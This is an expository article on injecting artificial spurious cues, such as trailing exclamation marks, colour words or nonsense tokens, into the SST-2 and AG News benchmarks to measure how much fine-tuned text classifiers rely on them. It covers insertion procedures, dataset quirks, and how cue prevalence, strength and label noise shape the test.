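# Injecting spurious cues into text classification benchmarks to test robustness

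## What an injected cue is and why researchers use one

Text classification assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "sports" or "business" for a news item. A classifier is a program that learns to do this from texts that people have already labelled. An injected-cue test checks what the classifier learned from those texts. The experimenter adds an artificial mark, such as an exclamation mark at the end, mostly to training texts with one label. The mark then predicts the label even though it is unrelated to the content. After training, the experimenter moves or removes the mark and checks whether the predictions change with it.

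Many of the classifiers in these tests start as pretrained language models such as BERT, a 2018 Google model that learned general patterns of English from a large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled examples of one task, adjusting its weights to predict those labels. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over all training examples.

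### SST-2 and AG News

SST-2 is the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) built the treebank from 11,855 sentences of Rotten Tomatoes film reviews and described it in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. A parser broke the sentences into 215,154 distinct phrases, and three people rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. SST-2 leaves out the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the total, and merges the remaining grades into two labels, which gives 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for validation and 1,821 for testing. One negative example is about a film that "doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor". The sentences have a mean length of 19 tokens (words or pieces of words) according to *UNMASK* (2026), so a single added "!" is about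 a twentieth of a typical input.

Many researchers use the GLUE version of SST-2 without mentioning that it differs from the original release. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine language tasks into one benchmark, and its SST-2 training file has 67,349 examples. The paper describes the labels as sentence-level, but the entire treebank has fewer than 12,000 sentences, so most of the examples must be phrases. Training on phrases and testing on whole sentences was an established convention by then, and *Learning to Embed Sentences Using Attentive Recursive Trees* (2018) follows it too. This matters for a cue test because a "!" added to a two-word phrase makes up a third of the input, and a random split can put phrases from the same sentence in both the training and test sets. GLUE also withholds the test labels, as *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers*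 (2023) notes, so an experimenter who needs labels to place the cue has to use the 872 validation sentences or the original release.

Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) built AG News for *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*. They started with 496,835 news articles from more than 2,000 sources, kept the four largest categories (World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech) and used only each article's title and short description. Each category has 30,000 training items and 1,900 test items. *A Multilingual Encoding Method for Text Classification and Dialect Identification* (2019) reproduces a World item titled "On front line of AIDS in Russia", whose description is about an industrial city northwest of Moscow.

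| Dataset | Labels | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, whole sentences | 2 | 6,920 | 872 | 1,821 |
| SST-2, GLUE version | 2 | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821 (labels withheld) |
| AG News | 4 | 120,000 | none supplied | 7,600 |

The classes are balanced in AG News and nearly balanced in SST-2, so random guessing gets about 25% on AG News and 50% on SST-2. The same accuracy after a cue changes can therefore mean quite different things on the two datasets. AG News is also fairly easy. In the 2015 comparison, a model that did little more than weigh short sequences of words got more than 92% of the test items right.

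### Spurious cues, shortcuts and reliance

A cue is any feature of the text that can predict the label, and many cues do so for good reason. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) counts the link between a word and a label as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. In film reviews, "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" have a genuine link to the label, while "Spielberg" does not, even though it also correlates strongly with positive reviews. The name "seagal", which refers to an actor known for martial-arts films, also lacks a genuine link, but the classifier examined in the paper gave it more weight than the word "failure".

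Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey of the field, put the emphasis elsewhere: a correlation is spurious because it tends to change when the data change. These two criteria can come apart. Spielberg's films might go on getting good reviews for decades, and the name would then be a stable predictor that still has no bearing on whether a given sentence is praise. An injected cue can meet both criteria by design, since the experimenter picks a mark with no bearing on the label and can reverse its association at will. (The exclamation mark is a slightly awkward case, because reviewers do use it to express enthusiasm.)

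A shortcut is a learned decision rule that uses a spurious cue in place of the content. Jiang and colleagues compare models that use shortcuts to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. A cue is a property of the dataset, and a particular model may never learn to use it, even if the cue is strong.

Researchers therefore have to test the model itself to measure its reliance on a cue. They change the cue, keep the rest of the text the same, and see how far the model's predictions change. Suppose an experimenter appends "!" to 100 test sentences and the model switches 30 of its answers from negative to positive. Because nothing else in the sentences changed, the exclamation marks must have caused those 30 switches. The experimenter could not have found that number by counting exclamation marks in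 the training data.

The logic of the whole test fits in a table. Take 1,000 training sentences, half of them positive and half negative, and add "!" to 450 of the positive ones and 50 of the negative ones. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

| | Ends in "!" | Does not end in "!" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 450 | 50 |
| Negative | 50 | 450 |

Half of the sentences carry the cue, so its prevalence is 50%. Of those, 90% are positive, so its strength is 90%. A model that answers "positive" whenever it finds a "!" and "negative" otherwise is right on 900 of the 1,000 sentences without using any of their words. It also scores 90% on a test set with the same proportions. A model that uses only the wording, and gets one sentence in ten wrong whatever the punctuation, might score 90% too, so overall accuracy cannot distinguish the two models.

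The two sparse cells, positive sentences without the mark and negative sentences with it, distinguish the two models. The punctuation model scores 0% on them, while the wording model still scores 90%. The complaint about intelligent humor, with "!" added to the end, belongs in the bottom left cell, and calling it positive is evidence that a model relies on the mark. This is why researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any of the four cells. Here it would be 0% for the punctuation model and 90% for the wording model. AG News has four topics, so giving each its own cue produces a table of sixteen cells, four full and twelve sparse.

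Fine-tuned models usually fall somewhere between these two extremes, and standard training can push them towards the cue. Training minimises the average error, and the 100 exceptions are a tenth of the examples in that average, so a model can reduce it a long way while getting every exception wrong. Jiang and colleagues add that models often learn spurious features early in training because these features are simple or strongly tied to the label. If the experimenter raises the cue's strength to 100% and empties the sparse cells on both sides, no training example contradicts the punctuation rule.

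### Why add a cue when natural ones exist

Ordinary datasets already contain many suspect cues. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) describes sentiment classifiers for which "7 out of 10" is enough to trigger a positive prediction, even after someone has rewritten the rest of the review to be negative. But a numerical rating is the reviewer's own verdict, and a person who read a hostile review ending in "7 out of 10" might hesitate too. Whether the phrase is spurious depends on what the label is supposed to record, and people can reasonably disagree about that. The question hardly arises with an injected cue, because the experimenter added it and knows that it came from a rule and not from a reviewer's opinion.

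Injecting a cue also lets researchers control its strength, or how well it predicts the label. The data determines the strength of a natural cue, and changing it means discarding or resampling texts, which changes the wording along with the cue. With an injected cue, researchers can train one model at a strength of 60%, another at 90% and a third at 100% on the same reviews. They can also choose how many texts contain the cue. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) were limited by using words already in the text when they tied "he" and "she" to the two sentiment labels. Only about 2% of the training data contained those pronouns, so they reported accuracy just for the test sentences that had one.

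An injected cue is also easier to remove cleanly than a natural one. Deleting a "!" that the experimenter added restores the original sentence exactly, whereas deleting "spielberg" may leave a sentence without a subject, and swapping in another director's name brings in whatever the model associates with that director. Every test sentence with an injected cue can therefore serve as its own control, which the definition of reliance requires and natural cues seldom allow.

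The artificiality of an injected cue is a limitation, as Rieger and colleagues acknowledged in their work on images. They called their coloured-digit experiment a toy example and pointed out that anyone could solve it by discarding the colour before training. They used it anyway because the artificial bias let them measure how much a network depended on colour. Similarly, a line of code can strip a trailing "!" from a text, but researchers add one to measure how much a classifier depends on it.

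### Uses and origins

Some researchers inject cues to study how models come to rely on them. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) inserts the word "honestly" into reviews with an adjustable probability for each rating. It also uses sets of synonyms as cues, and categories, such as whether an added sentence names a country or a city. Each dataset has an "anti-test set" with the probabilities reversed. The design shows whether a model learns only a fixed word or also a more abstract pattern.

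Other researchers use injected cues to compare training methods meant to make a model ignore spurious cues, because the injected cue gives every method the same known problem. For example, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) assigns one colour word (red, blue, green or yellow) to each AG News topic to test invariant risk minimisation. This method looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across parts of the training data.

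Finally, researchers use injected cues to test explanation methods, which score the words of an input by how much each contributed to a prediction. Nobody knows the right scores for natural text, so Filippova and Ebert planted nonsense tokens, confirmed that the model used them, and then checked which methods ranked those tokens at the top.

The technique came to text from image research. Rieger and colleagues took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, gave each digit from 0 to 9 its own colour in training, and inverted the colours at test. A network with standard training classified only 0.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. A score that far below chance means the network was relying on colour, which led it to wrong answers. Colour was an unusually strong cue. When the cue was a grey patch in a corner of the image, a network trained the same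 way still classified 60.1% correctly.

Their text experiment used SST and two indicator words, "text" for positive and "video" for negative, inserted at random positions in the training sentences. On test sentences without the bias, accuracy was 56.6%, not much better than chance. This failure differs from the one with the digits because the test left out the cue instead of reversing it, so the low score means that the network had learned little about sentiment beyond the two words.

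In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) added commas and full stops to IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews, to test whether their method for selecting the words a prediction is based on would leave out the punctuation. They split the training data into two parts, called environments, in which the punctuation matched the label 90% and 70% of the time. In the test data it matched only 10% and 30% of the time, so a model that relied on it would usually be wrong. The idea of environments came from the 2019 paper that introduced invariant risk minimisation.

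The validity of such tests is disputed, because an injected cue does predict the label in the training data, so a model that uses it has arguably learned what the experimenter taught. It is also unclear whether findings about a comma or a colour word apply to cues like "spielberg", which are rarer, less reliable and harder to separate from the rest of the sentence.

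## Choosing a cue and inserting it into SST-2 or AG News

A good cue is rare in the original data, is unrelated to the label, leaves the text readable and reaches the model intact. Few cues meet all four criteria. A nonsense string is rare and meaningless, but it doesn't look like normal writing. An exclamation mark looks ordinary because people already use it, which also makes it less likely to be rare in the original data. The experimenter has to decide which flaw would harm the test least.

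### Kinds of cue

Punctuation disturbs a text least. A final "!" leaves the grammar intact, and few readers would notice it. But a pretrained model may already associate exclamation marks with enthusiasm from its pretraining. That is a problem on SST-2, where the label records sentiment, but less of a problem on AG News, because an exclamation mark has little to do with whether a story belongs under Business or World.

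A nonsense string has no earlier associations. Filippova and Ebert used "#0" and "#1", which did not occur in their datasets, and added both to the model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can read. Without that step, BERT's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) would split "#0" into "#" and "0", which both appear in ordinary text. But the model has to learn a new vocabulary entry from the injected examples alone, whereas it already knows something about most real cues. Filippova and Ebert note that an existing word also works, as long as no training example contradicts the rule.

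A common word can also serve as a cue. Rieger and colleagues chose "text" and "video" because neither occurred in their copy of the treebank but both had an entry in Word2Vec, a ready-made table that represents each word as a list of numbers. Systems built on such a table usually give all missing words the same entry, so the network might have received the same input for two invented strings. A seemingly neutral word may already be associated with one label. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* assigned colour words to the AG News topics, but "red" also appears in news stories about the Red Sox and Red Hat, each of which belongs mostly to one topic.

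Names make more realistic cues, and an experimenter can swap one for another without breaking the sentence. In a second experiment, on IMDB reviews, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* used software to find actors' names and replaced eligible ones at a rate of 5%, mostly with Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. A pretrained model may already associate Freeman with better films and Sandler with worse ones. Repeating the experiment with the names exchanged is one way to measure how much this association contributes to the results.

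A set phrase such as "7 out of 10", where "7" alone is not a cue, tests whether a model can learn a combination. Filippova and Ebert built two artificial versions. In one, "#0" or "#1" determined the label only if a third token was also in the text. In the other, "#0" and "#1" were both always present, and their order determined the label. They also inserted single tokens from these rules into some of the otherwise unmodified examples, without changing the labels, so that the model couldn't identify synthetic examples just by the presence of a strange token.

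Unlike most others, their procedure changes the label to fit the cue. They drew a text at random, inserted the cue and then gave the text the label paired with that cue, so a hostile review could end up labelled positive. This suited their purpose, since they needed a model that was certain to use the cue. In a robustness test, the label should stay as the annotators left it and the cue should be chosen according to the label, because changing labels to fit the cue trains the model to ignore the text.

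### Position and absence

A punctuation cue fits naturally at the end of the text and is easy to remove there, but it is the first thing lost when software truncates a long input. Placing the cue at the start avoids this problem. Rieger et al. and Filippova and Ebert both inserted cues at random positions, which prevents the model from finding the cue by position alone but interrupts the sentence. Position can also affect how strongly a model comes to rely on the cue.

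*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* inserted the colour word before every occurrence of certain function words, such as "the", "of" and "to". This was meant to spread the cue over the whole article, so that a model would be more likely to learn it in standard training. An article with ten of these words therefore gets ten copies of the cue, while a very short one may get one or none.

The experimenter also has to decide whether the absence of the cue should predict a label. In the example of 1,000 sentences above, 450 of the 500 sentences without a "!" were negative, so the absence of the mark predicted the label as well as its presence did. If the experimenter deleted every "!" from the test sentences to make a clean set, a model that relies on the mark would lean towards "negative" on every sentence, and its accuracy would not show how well it uses the rest of the text.

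Giving each label its own cue removes this asymmetry, but if every training text has a cue, as in the "text" and "video" experiment, the model encounters no text without one until the test. A safer design uses one cue per label and leaves a good share of both classes unmarked. Filippova and Ebert's datasets do leave many texts unmarked for the single-token cue. The synthetic examples enlarged each dataset by 20%, so five-sixths of the training texts were original and had no cue, and the cue's absence gave the model no information about the label beyond the class proportions. On AG News, if only Business texts had a cue, its absence would be weak evidence against Business and no evidence about the other three topics.

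### Appending a mark

The simplest procedure appends "!" to a chosen proportion of the texts in each class. Most full sentences already end in a full stop, so this produces ". !", which hardly anyone writes. Replacing the full stop with "!" removes one punctuation mark as well as adding another. The procedure below avoids both problems by removing the final punctuation from every text, whether or not it receives "!".

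```
prepare(texts, labels, target, p_target, p_other, gap, seed):
    start a random number generator with seed
    for each text and its label:
        base = text without final spaces and final . ! ?
        base = base with every remaining "!" changed to "."
        p = p_target if label is target, otherwise p_other
        marked = (next random number from 0 to 1) < p
        output = base + gap + "!" if marked, otherwise base
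        save text, base, output, label and marked
```

With "positive" as the target and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives roughly the table of 450 and 50 shown earlier. An experimenter who wants those exact counts can shuffle each class and mark the first 450 or 50 examples. The "gap" is a space for SST-2, which separates punctuation from words, and an empty string for AG News. Saving the unmarked base text lets the experimenter later show the model the same sentence with and without the cue.

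| | SST-2, negative | AG News, Business |
|---|---|---|
| Original | the movie is well done , but slow . | Wall St. Bears Claw Back Into the Black (Reuters) […] are seeing green again. |
| Without the cue | the movie is well done , but slow | Wall St. Bears Claw Back Into the Black (Reuters) […] are seeing green again |
| With the cue | the movie is well done , but slow ! | Wall St. Bears Claw Back Into the Black (Reuters) […] are seeing green again! |

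If the mark points to "positive", the marked SST-2 sentence is one of the exceptions, because its label is negative. Choosing "green" as the cue for an AG News topic would create a different problem, because the AG News item already contains the word in "seeing green again".

### Natural occurrences of the cue

Before inserting anything, the experimenter should count how many texts already contain the cue, and how many end in it, for each label and each split. Even a few existing cases can matter when the injected cue is rare. Suppose a control condition adds "!" to 25 positive and 25 negative sentences, so that it predicts nothing. If another 20 positive sentences already had a "!", the strength of the cue is 45 out of 70, or 64%, instead of the 50% the control requires.

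Natural occurrences of the cue then have to be removed from both the training and test data. A punctuation mark at the end of a text can be deleted. A mark in the middle usually separates two sentences, so the procedure above changes it to a full stop. If the cue is a word, it is often better to drop the few texts that contain it than to delete the word from them.

Removing natural occurrences of "!" from the dataset does not remove what the model learned about it in pretraining. To measure the effect of that learning, the experimenter can train a model on the same data without any injected marks and give it the test sentences with and without "!". Any change in its predictions must come from associations the experiment did not create.

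### Phrases and sentences in SST-2

An end-of-text cue also poses a problem on SST-2 because the GLUE training file consists mostly of phrases. TensorFlow's documentation repeats GLUE's statement that SST-2 uses only sentence-level labels, and none of the three fields it lists (a number, a label and the text) indicates whether an item is a full sentence.

Potts (2022), one of the treebank's creators, provides better documentation with the copy he distributes for a Stanford course. A column marks each item as a full example or a part of one, and Potts explains that parts occur only in the training file. *Interpreting Sentiment Composition with Latent Semantic Tree* (2023) also treats the two versions as separate settings, with either 6,920 sentences or 98,794 phrases for training. Its phrase count differs from GLUE's, and a Hugging Face page for another copy gives 76,961. "SST-2 with phrases"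 can therefore refer to several datasets, so a report of an experiment should name the file used.

Phrases mostly come from inside a sentence, so most end in a word, while most full sentences end in a punctuation mark. Suppose an experimenter appends "!" to positive training phrases without removing any existing punctuation. Few other training texts end in punctuation, so the model might learn that any final punctuation mark signals a positive text. Nearly every validation sentence ends in a full stop, including those meant to be free of the cue. The model could therefore treat sentences with and without the added "!" alike, and the experimenter would conclude that it hardly relies on the cue. Counting the share of texts in each split that end in ".", "!" or "?" would quickly reveal the mismatch.

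Stripping final punctuation from both splits solves this problem, and training on the 6,920 full sentences solves several others. The treebank labels every word, so a lone "!" can be a training example if the raters found it positive. Phrases also repeat. Potts, in *Supervised sentiment analysis*, counts 260,184 non-neutral training items when phrases are included, but the notebook's figures add up to only 77,616 after duplicates are removed. If the copies stay in and "!" is added at random, the same phrase will appear under the same label both with and without it, which gives the model direct evidence that the mark does not matter. Only ten of the 8,544 full sentences are duplicates.

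The course version is also easier to split. GLUE's test labels are not public, so *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) used 20% of the GLUE training file for validation and the official validation set for testing. Potts's file lists the parent sentence's number for every phrase, so an experimenter can keep phrases from the same sentence in the same split.

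### Tokenizers and truncation

The spacing before a punctuation cue can change which token the model receives. BERT's tokenizer separates punctuation from words, so "slow!" and "slow !" produce the same tokens. RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind, has one token for a "!" that follows a space and another for a "!" attached to a word, so the spacing in SST-2 affects which token the cue becomes. Potts describes the dataset's format as a relic of how the treebank's creators parsed the sentences and recommends a standard tool that joins the punctuation back on. Whether or not the experimenter uses it, the training and test texts need the same treatment. A search for natural occurrences of the cue can also miss some if it covers only one of the two forms.

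Truncation is the other risk, because models accept inputs up to a set length and the usual software cuts off the rest. The longest SST-2 item has 66 tokens according to *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings*. *Sparse Teachers Can Be Dense with Knowledge* (2022) set the limit at 64, which would remove a cue at the end of only the very longest items. But *On Inductive Biases* also tried a limit of 30, short enough to cut many full sentences, given a mean length of 19. AG News items are longer than those in SST-2.

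Losing these marks makes the cue rarer than the experimenter intended. Because the lost marks all come from long texts, the cue also becomes associated with short texts. To catch this, the experimenter can check that the count of the cue's token in the tokenized inputs equals the number of marks inserted.

### Source tags and leftover markup in AG News

AG News already contains natural cues. The Business item in the table has a title ending in "(Reuters)" and a description starting with "Reuters -". Other items name the Associated Press or Agence France-Presse in the same way, and some name specialist websites. The Hugging Face version, *AG's News Corpus*, has only two fields, text and label, so the classifier reads these tags as part of the text.

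A source tag can predict a story's topic without describing it, because a technology site publishes mostly technology stories. A model that already gets some help from these tags has less to gain from an injected colour word, and a cue placed at the start of the description will often sit beside a tag. Counting the common tags by topic will show whether they are unevenly distributed. If they are, the experimenter can delete them from all splits or at least check that they appear equally often in marked and unmarked texts.

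The articles also contain leftover web formatting, which rules out some cues. In many items, "#39;" replaces an apostrophe, "quot;" a quotation mark, and a stray backslash a line break. Some also have fragments of HTML tags. A "#" or a ";" would be a reasonable cue on SST-2, but on AG News both marks are already common because BERT's tokenizer splits every "#39;" into "#", "39" and ";". It is safest to convert the codes back into ordinary characters before counting anything.

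### Replacing words instead of adding them

All the procedures described so far make a text longer or stranger. Rieger and colleagues compared insertion with replacement by making three versions of the treebank data. They trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, on each version and tested each model on text without the artificial bias.

| Change to the training text | Share of the data affected | Accuracy after standard training |
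|---|---|---|
| Insert "text" (positive) or "video" (negative) | 100% | 56.6% |
| Use only "a" in positive and only "the" in negative texts | 27% | 57.8% |
| Use only "she" in positive and only "he" in negative texts | about 2% | 64.2%, on sentences with a pronoun |

The inserted words produced sentences such as "the video movie is well done, but slow". For the second version, Rieger and colleagues chose articles because exchanging "the" and "a" leaves sentence structure intact. The results read better, and "it's not the great monster movie" could pass for a real review. Replacing pronouns also keeps the grammar, but the result may not make sense, as in "pacino is the best she's been in years".

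The three accuracies are not directly comparable. "Text" and "video" are absent from the test sentences, so the first accuracy measures how well the network does without any cue. Articles and pronouns remain in the test sentences but no longer match the label, so a network that relies on them gets misleading signals about half the time. Removing the cue from the second test would require deleting every article.

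The 57.8% is also puzzling. If 27% of the test sentences contain an article and the network is at chance on those but 80% accurate on the rest, overall accuracy should be about 72%. The reported figure may cover only the sentences with an article, but the paper describes that restriction only for the pronouns. Anyone who uses replacement should report accuracy separately for texts with and without the replaced words.

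### Selecting texts instead of editing them

Subsampling creates a correlation without editing any text. The experimenter chooses a word already in the data and keeps or discards examples until the word predicts the label. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this with Amazon product reviews in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*. They filtered the training set so that every remaining review with the word "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative. They also filtered a dataset of online comments so that every remaining comment with "people" was toxic. For comparison, they drew random samples of the same size from the unfiltered data, so that the amount of training text could not explain a difference in results.

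RoBERTa trained on the filtered reviews scored 95.7% on reviews with the same bias but only 53.3% on unfiltered reviews that contained one of the two words. When trained on the random sample, it scored 95.6% on those unfiltered reviews. On the comments, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 50.3%.

The main attraction of subsampling is that it produces these large effects with text that people actually wrote. But discarding every negative review that mentions a book also discards most complaints about dull chapters and weak endings, and a model trained without such complaints may misjudge them for that reason alone. Comparing it with a model trained on a random sample of equal size does not control for this loss of content. Chew and colleagues do have evidence that the words themselves played a part. The words that the model represented most similarly to "movie" included "film" and "music" before fine-tuning,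 and "disappointing" and "flawed" afterwards.

Subsampling also discards a lot of data, and it works only for words that are common enough. "Book" and "movie" appear in many Amazon reviews, and the researchers started with 50,000 reviews. SST-2 has 6,920 training sentences, and few words unrelated to sentiment occur in more than a small fraction of them. Lowering the strength of a natural cue can mean discarding even more. Chew and colleagues report that 92% of the SST-2 examples with "spielberg" are positive. Bringing that down to 50% by discarding examples would mean throwing away 84 of every 100 that contain the name.

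Injection avoids these losses, but the sentences containing the cue are artificial. This is usually acceptable when the cue is punctuation or a single word, because each test sentence can still serve as its own control.

Changing an article's length means cutting or padding it, so an experimenter who wants to use length as a cue and leave the wording alone has to select articles that already have the right length. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* did this with AG News. It divided the articles into four groups by number of characters and paired the shortest group with World, the next with Sports, the third with Business and the longest with Sci/Tech. In the two parts of the training data, 70% and 90% of the articles had the length paired with their topic, and in the test data none did. Selection doesn't produce a second version of each article at a different length, so the experimenter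 has to infer the model's reliance on length from its accuracy on different articles.

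## Setting how often the cue appears and how well it predicts the label

The insertion procedure above takes two probabilities, one for marking a text that has the target label and one for marking any other text. Together with the class sizes, they determine how useful the cue is to a model. Papers often report only one figure, such as "a 90% correlation", but the same figure can describe training sets in which the cue is much more or less useful.

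### What "90%" can mean

In the notation of probability, prevalence is P(cue) and strength is P(label | cue), the probability of the label given the cue. The probability of the cue given the label, P(cue | label), runs in the other direction. It is the share of texts with a given label that carry the cue, and it has a separate value for each label. For a cue that points to "positive", the three are related as follows:

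```
P(cue | positive) = prevalence × strength / P(positive)
P(cue | negative) = prevalence × (1 − strength) / P(negative)
```

The insertion procedure uses the two probabilities on the left-hand sides. To get a prevalence of 25% and a strength of 90% with balanced classes, an experimenter would mark 45% of the positive texts and 5% of the negative ones. Some combinations are impossible because neither probability can exceed 1. At a strength of 90%, for example, prevalence cannot go above 55.6%, because at that point every positive text is already marked.

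The table shows four ways to mark 10,000 texts, half positive and half negative. A paper could describe any of them as "90%". The last column gives the accuracy of a rule that predicts "positive" if the cue is present and "negative" otherwise.

| Rule for marking | Positive texts marked | Negative texts marked | Prevalence | Strength | Cue-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of positive texts, 10% of negative | 4,500 | 500 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
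| 90% of positive texts, no negative | 4,500 | 0 | 45% | 100% | 95% |
| 90% of positive texts, 50% of negative | 4,500 | 2,500 | 70% | 64% | 70% |
| 25% of all texts, 90% of them positive | 2,250 | 250 | 25% | 90% | 70% |

*IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) defines strength and prevalence in this way and remarks that earlier work on invariant risk minimisation had overlooked prevalence. The last row is a realistic setting, since *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses the same prevalence and strength for a "!!" cue.

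With more than two labels, it also matters how the cue is chosen when it is not set to the true label. Several papers on this question use natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) puts the name of a label in front of the second sentence. This is the true label with a probability called the cheating rate, and a random label otherwise. A random label is right a third of the time, so a cheating rate of 0.9 produces a cue that agrees with the label in 93.3% of examples. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) uses the same symbol for its probability but otherwise picks one of the two wrong labels, so its 0.9 means exactly 90%. The two scales differ more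 at the low end. At zero, He and colleagues' cue carries no information, while Sanh and colleagues' cue is always wrong.

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) creates one of its cues by giving 80% of the examples a token that matches the label with 90% probability and the other 20% a random token. Overall, the token agrees with the label 78.7% of the time. But a second token, at the end of the sentence, shows which group an example belongs to, so a model that uses both tokens can learn when to rely on the first.

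### How much the cue tells a model

The first and last rows of the table have the same strength, but the cue is worth much more in the first. At a prevalence of 50%, the cue-only rule is right on 90% of the texts, as in the earlier example of 1,000 sentences. At a prevalence of 25%, it is right on 2,250 marked positive texts and 4,750 unmarked negative ones, or 7,000 of the 10,000. The general formula for two balanced classes is:

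```
cue-only accuracy = 0.5 + prevalence × (2 × strength − 1)
```

This formula assumes a strength of at least 50%. The rule's advantage over guessing is proportional to prevalence, so halving the number of marked texts halves that advantage.

Accuracy is a coarse measure, because it counts only whether the rule's best guess is right. Mutual information, measured in bits, also takes into account how certain each guess is. It is the uncertainty about the label before looking for the cue, minus the average uncertainty afterwards. If one label has probability p and the other 1 − p, the uncertainty is:

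```
h(p) = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)
```

With balanced classes, the uncertainty about the label is h(0.5), or 1 bit, before checking for the cue. When the cue appears in 50% of texts, 90% of the texts with it are positive and 90% of those without it are negative. The remaining uncertainty is h(0.9), or 0.469 bits, in both groups, so the cue gives 1 − 0.469 = 0.53 bits of information about the label.

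At a prevalence of 25%, the uncertainty for marked texts is again 0.469 bits. Of the 7,500 unmarked texts, 4,750 (63.3%) are negative, so their uncertainty is 0.948 bits. The average uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.469 + 0.75 × 0.948 = 0.828 bits, so the cue carries about 0.17 bits of information about the label, less than a third of what it carried before at the same strength.

Half of the 0.53 bits comes from texts without the cue, because its absence predicts "negative" as reliably as its presence predicts "positive". Suppose the experimenter instead gives each label its own cue, puts each cue on a quarter of the texts, and leaves the remaining half without a cue and balanced between the labels. Half of the texts still carry a cue with a strength of 90%, but cue-only accuracy is now 70% and the information falls to 0.27 bits. An experimenter who changes from one cue to two should therefore expect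 a weaker effect, even if the reported prevalence and strength are the same.

### The same calculation on AG News

On AG News, the gap between settings can be wider. If each topic has its own cue, every article contains a cue, and the cue matches the article's label 90% of the time, the cue-only rule is 90% accurate. With four balanced topics, the label has 2 bits of uncertainty, and the cue removes 1.37 of them if its errors are spread evenly over the other three topics.

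Now suppose the only cue is for Sports, with a prevalence of 10% and a strength of 90%. The cue appears in 12,000 of the 120,000 training articles, 10,800 about Sports and 400 from each other topic. Of the unmarked articles, 19,200 are about Sports and 29,600 are from each other topic. The most accurate version of the rule answers "Sports" when the cue is present and one fixed other topic when it is absent. It is right on 10,800 + 29,600 = 40,400 articles, or about 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. The cue carries about 0.16 of the 2 bits.

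A paper could call both of these "a 90% cue on AG News". The first lets a model fit most of the training labels, while the second mainly helps on one article in ten. The maximum prevalence of a single cue is also lower in AG News, because each topic has only a quarter of the articles. At a strength of 90%, the cue can appear in at most 27.8% of articles.

### Three ways to generate the correlation

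*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* compares three mechanisms that could produce the same counts of the cue with each label, so the counts alone do not show how the correlation arose.

The simplest mechanism is to choose the cue according to the label, as in the insertion procedure above. In the paper's version, a colour word agreed with the topic 70% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other, so the agreement was 80% in the combined data used for standard training. This mechanism changes neither the labels nor the rest of the text, which makes it the natural default for a robustness test.

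A hidden common cause can also connect the cue and the label. For example, a review site might add an exclamation mark to everything it publishes and also have unusually generous raters. The site would affect both the punctuation and the ratings, but neither would affect the other. To simulate this on AG News, the paper gave each article a hidden topic, which was the true topic for half of the articles and a random one for the rest. If the hidden topic differed from the true one, it replaced the recorded label with 80% probability. The colour word then followed the hidden topic, with an error rate of 1% in one half of the training data and 10% in the other.

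The hidden topic differs from the true one in 37.5% of articles, so the procedure mislabels 30% of the training set. The recorded label matches the article's true topic 70% of the time, but it matches the colour word roughly 92% of the time in one half and 83% in the other, so the colour predicts the label better than the content does. This mechanism therefore differs from the first in how reliable the labels are as well as in where the cue comes from. The test has to use the original labels, as the paper's did, or a model would get credit for reproducing the errors.

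The third mechanism is selective sampling, which produced the article-length cue described earlier. The paper also sampled IMDB plot descriptions this way, keeping mostly long romances and short thrillers. If the cue matches the label in half of 10,000 texts, raising the match rate to 90% means keeping all 5,000 matching texts and only 556 of the others, which discards 44% of the data.

Invariant risk minimisation did better than standard training under all three mechanisms, so the origin of the correlation may matter less than expected for that method. The first mechanism is enough for most tests of a classifier. The second is useful for studying biased labelling, and the third for studying biased data collection.

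### Why label noise makes a cue more attractive

Experimenters sometimes randomly change some of the training labels before inserting the cue. Otherwise, the content of the text may predict the label so well that a model gains little from using the cue.

Suppose a dataset has two balanced classes, the content determines the original label perfectly, and the cue agrees with the recorded label 90% of the time. If the experimenter flips 20% of the labels and then inserts the cue according to the new ones, the content predicts the recorded label only 80% of the time, while the cue still predicts it 90% of the time. The two are equally predictive at a noise rate of 10%, and above that the cue is the better predictor.

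The order of the two steps matters. If the experimenter inserts the cue first and then flips the labels, the noise weakens the cue too. The cue then agrees with the recorded label in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the texts, which makes it a worse predictor than the content. If a report mentions 20% noise and a 90% cue without giving the order, readers can't tell whether the cue or the content was the better predictor.

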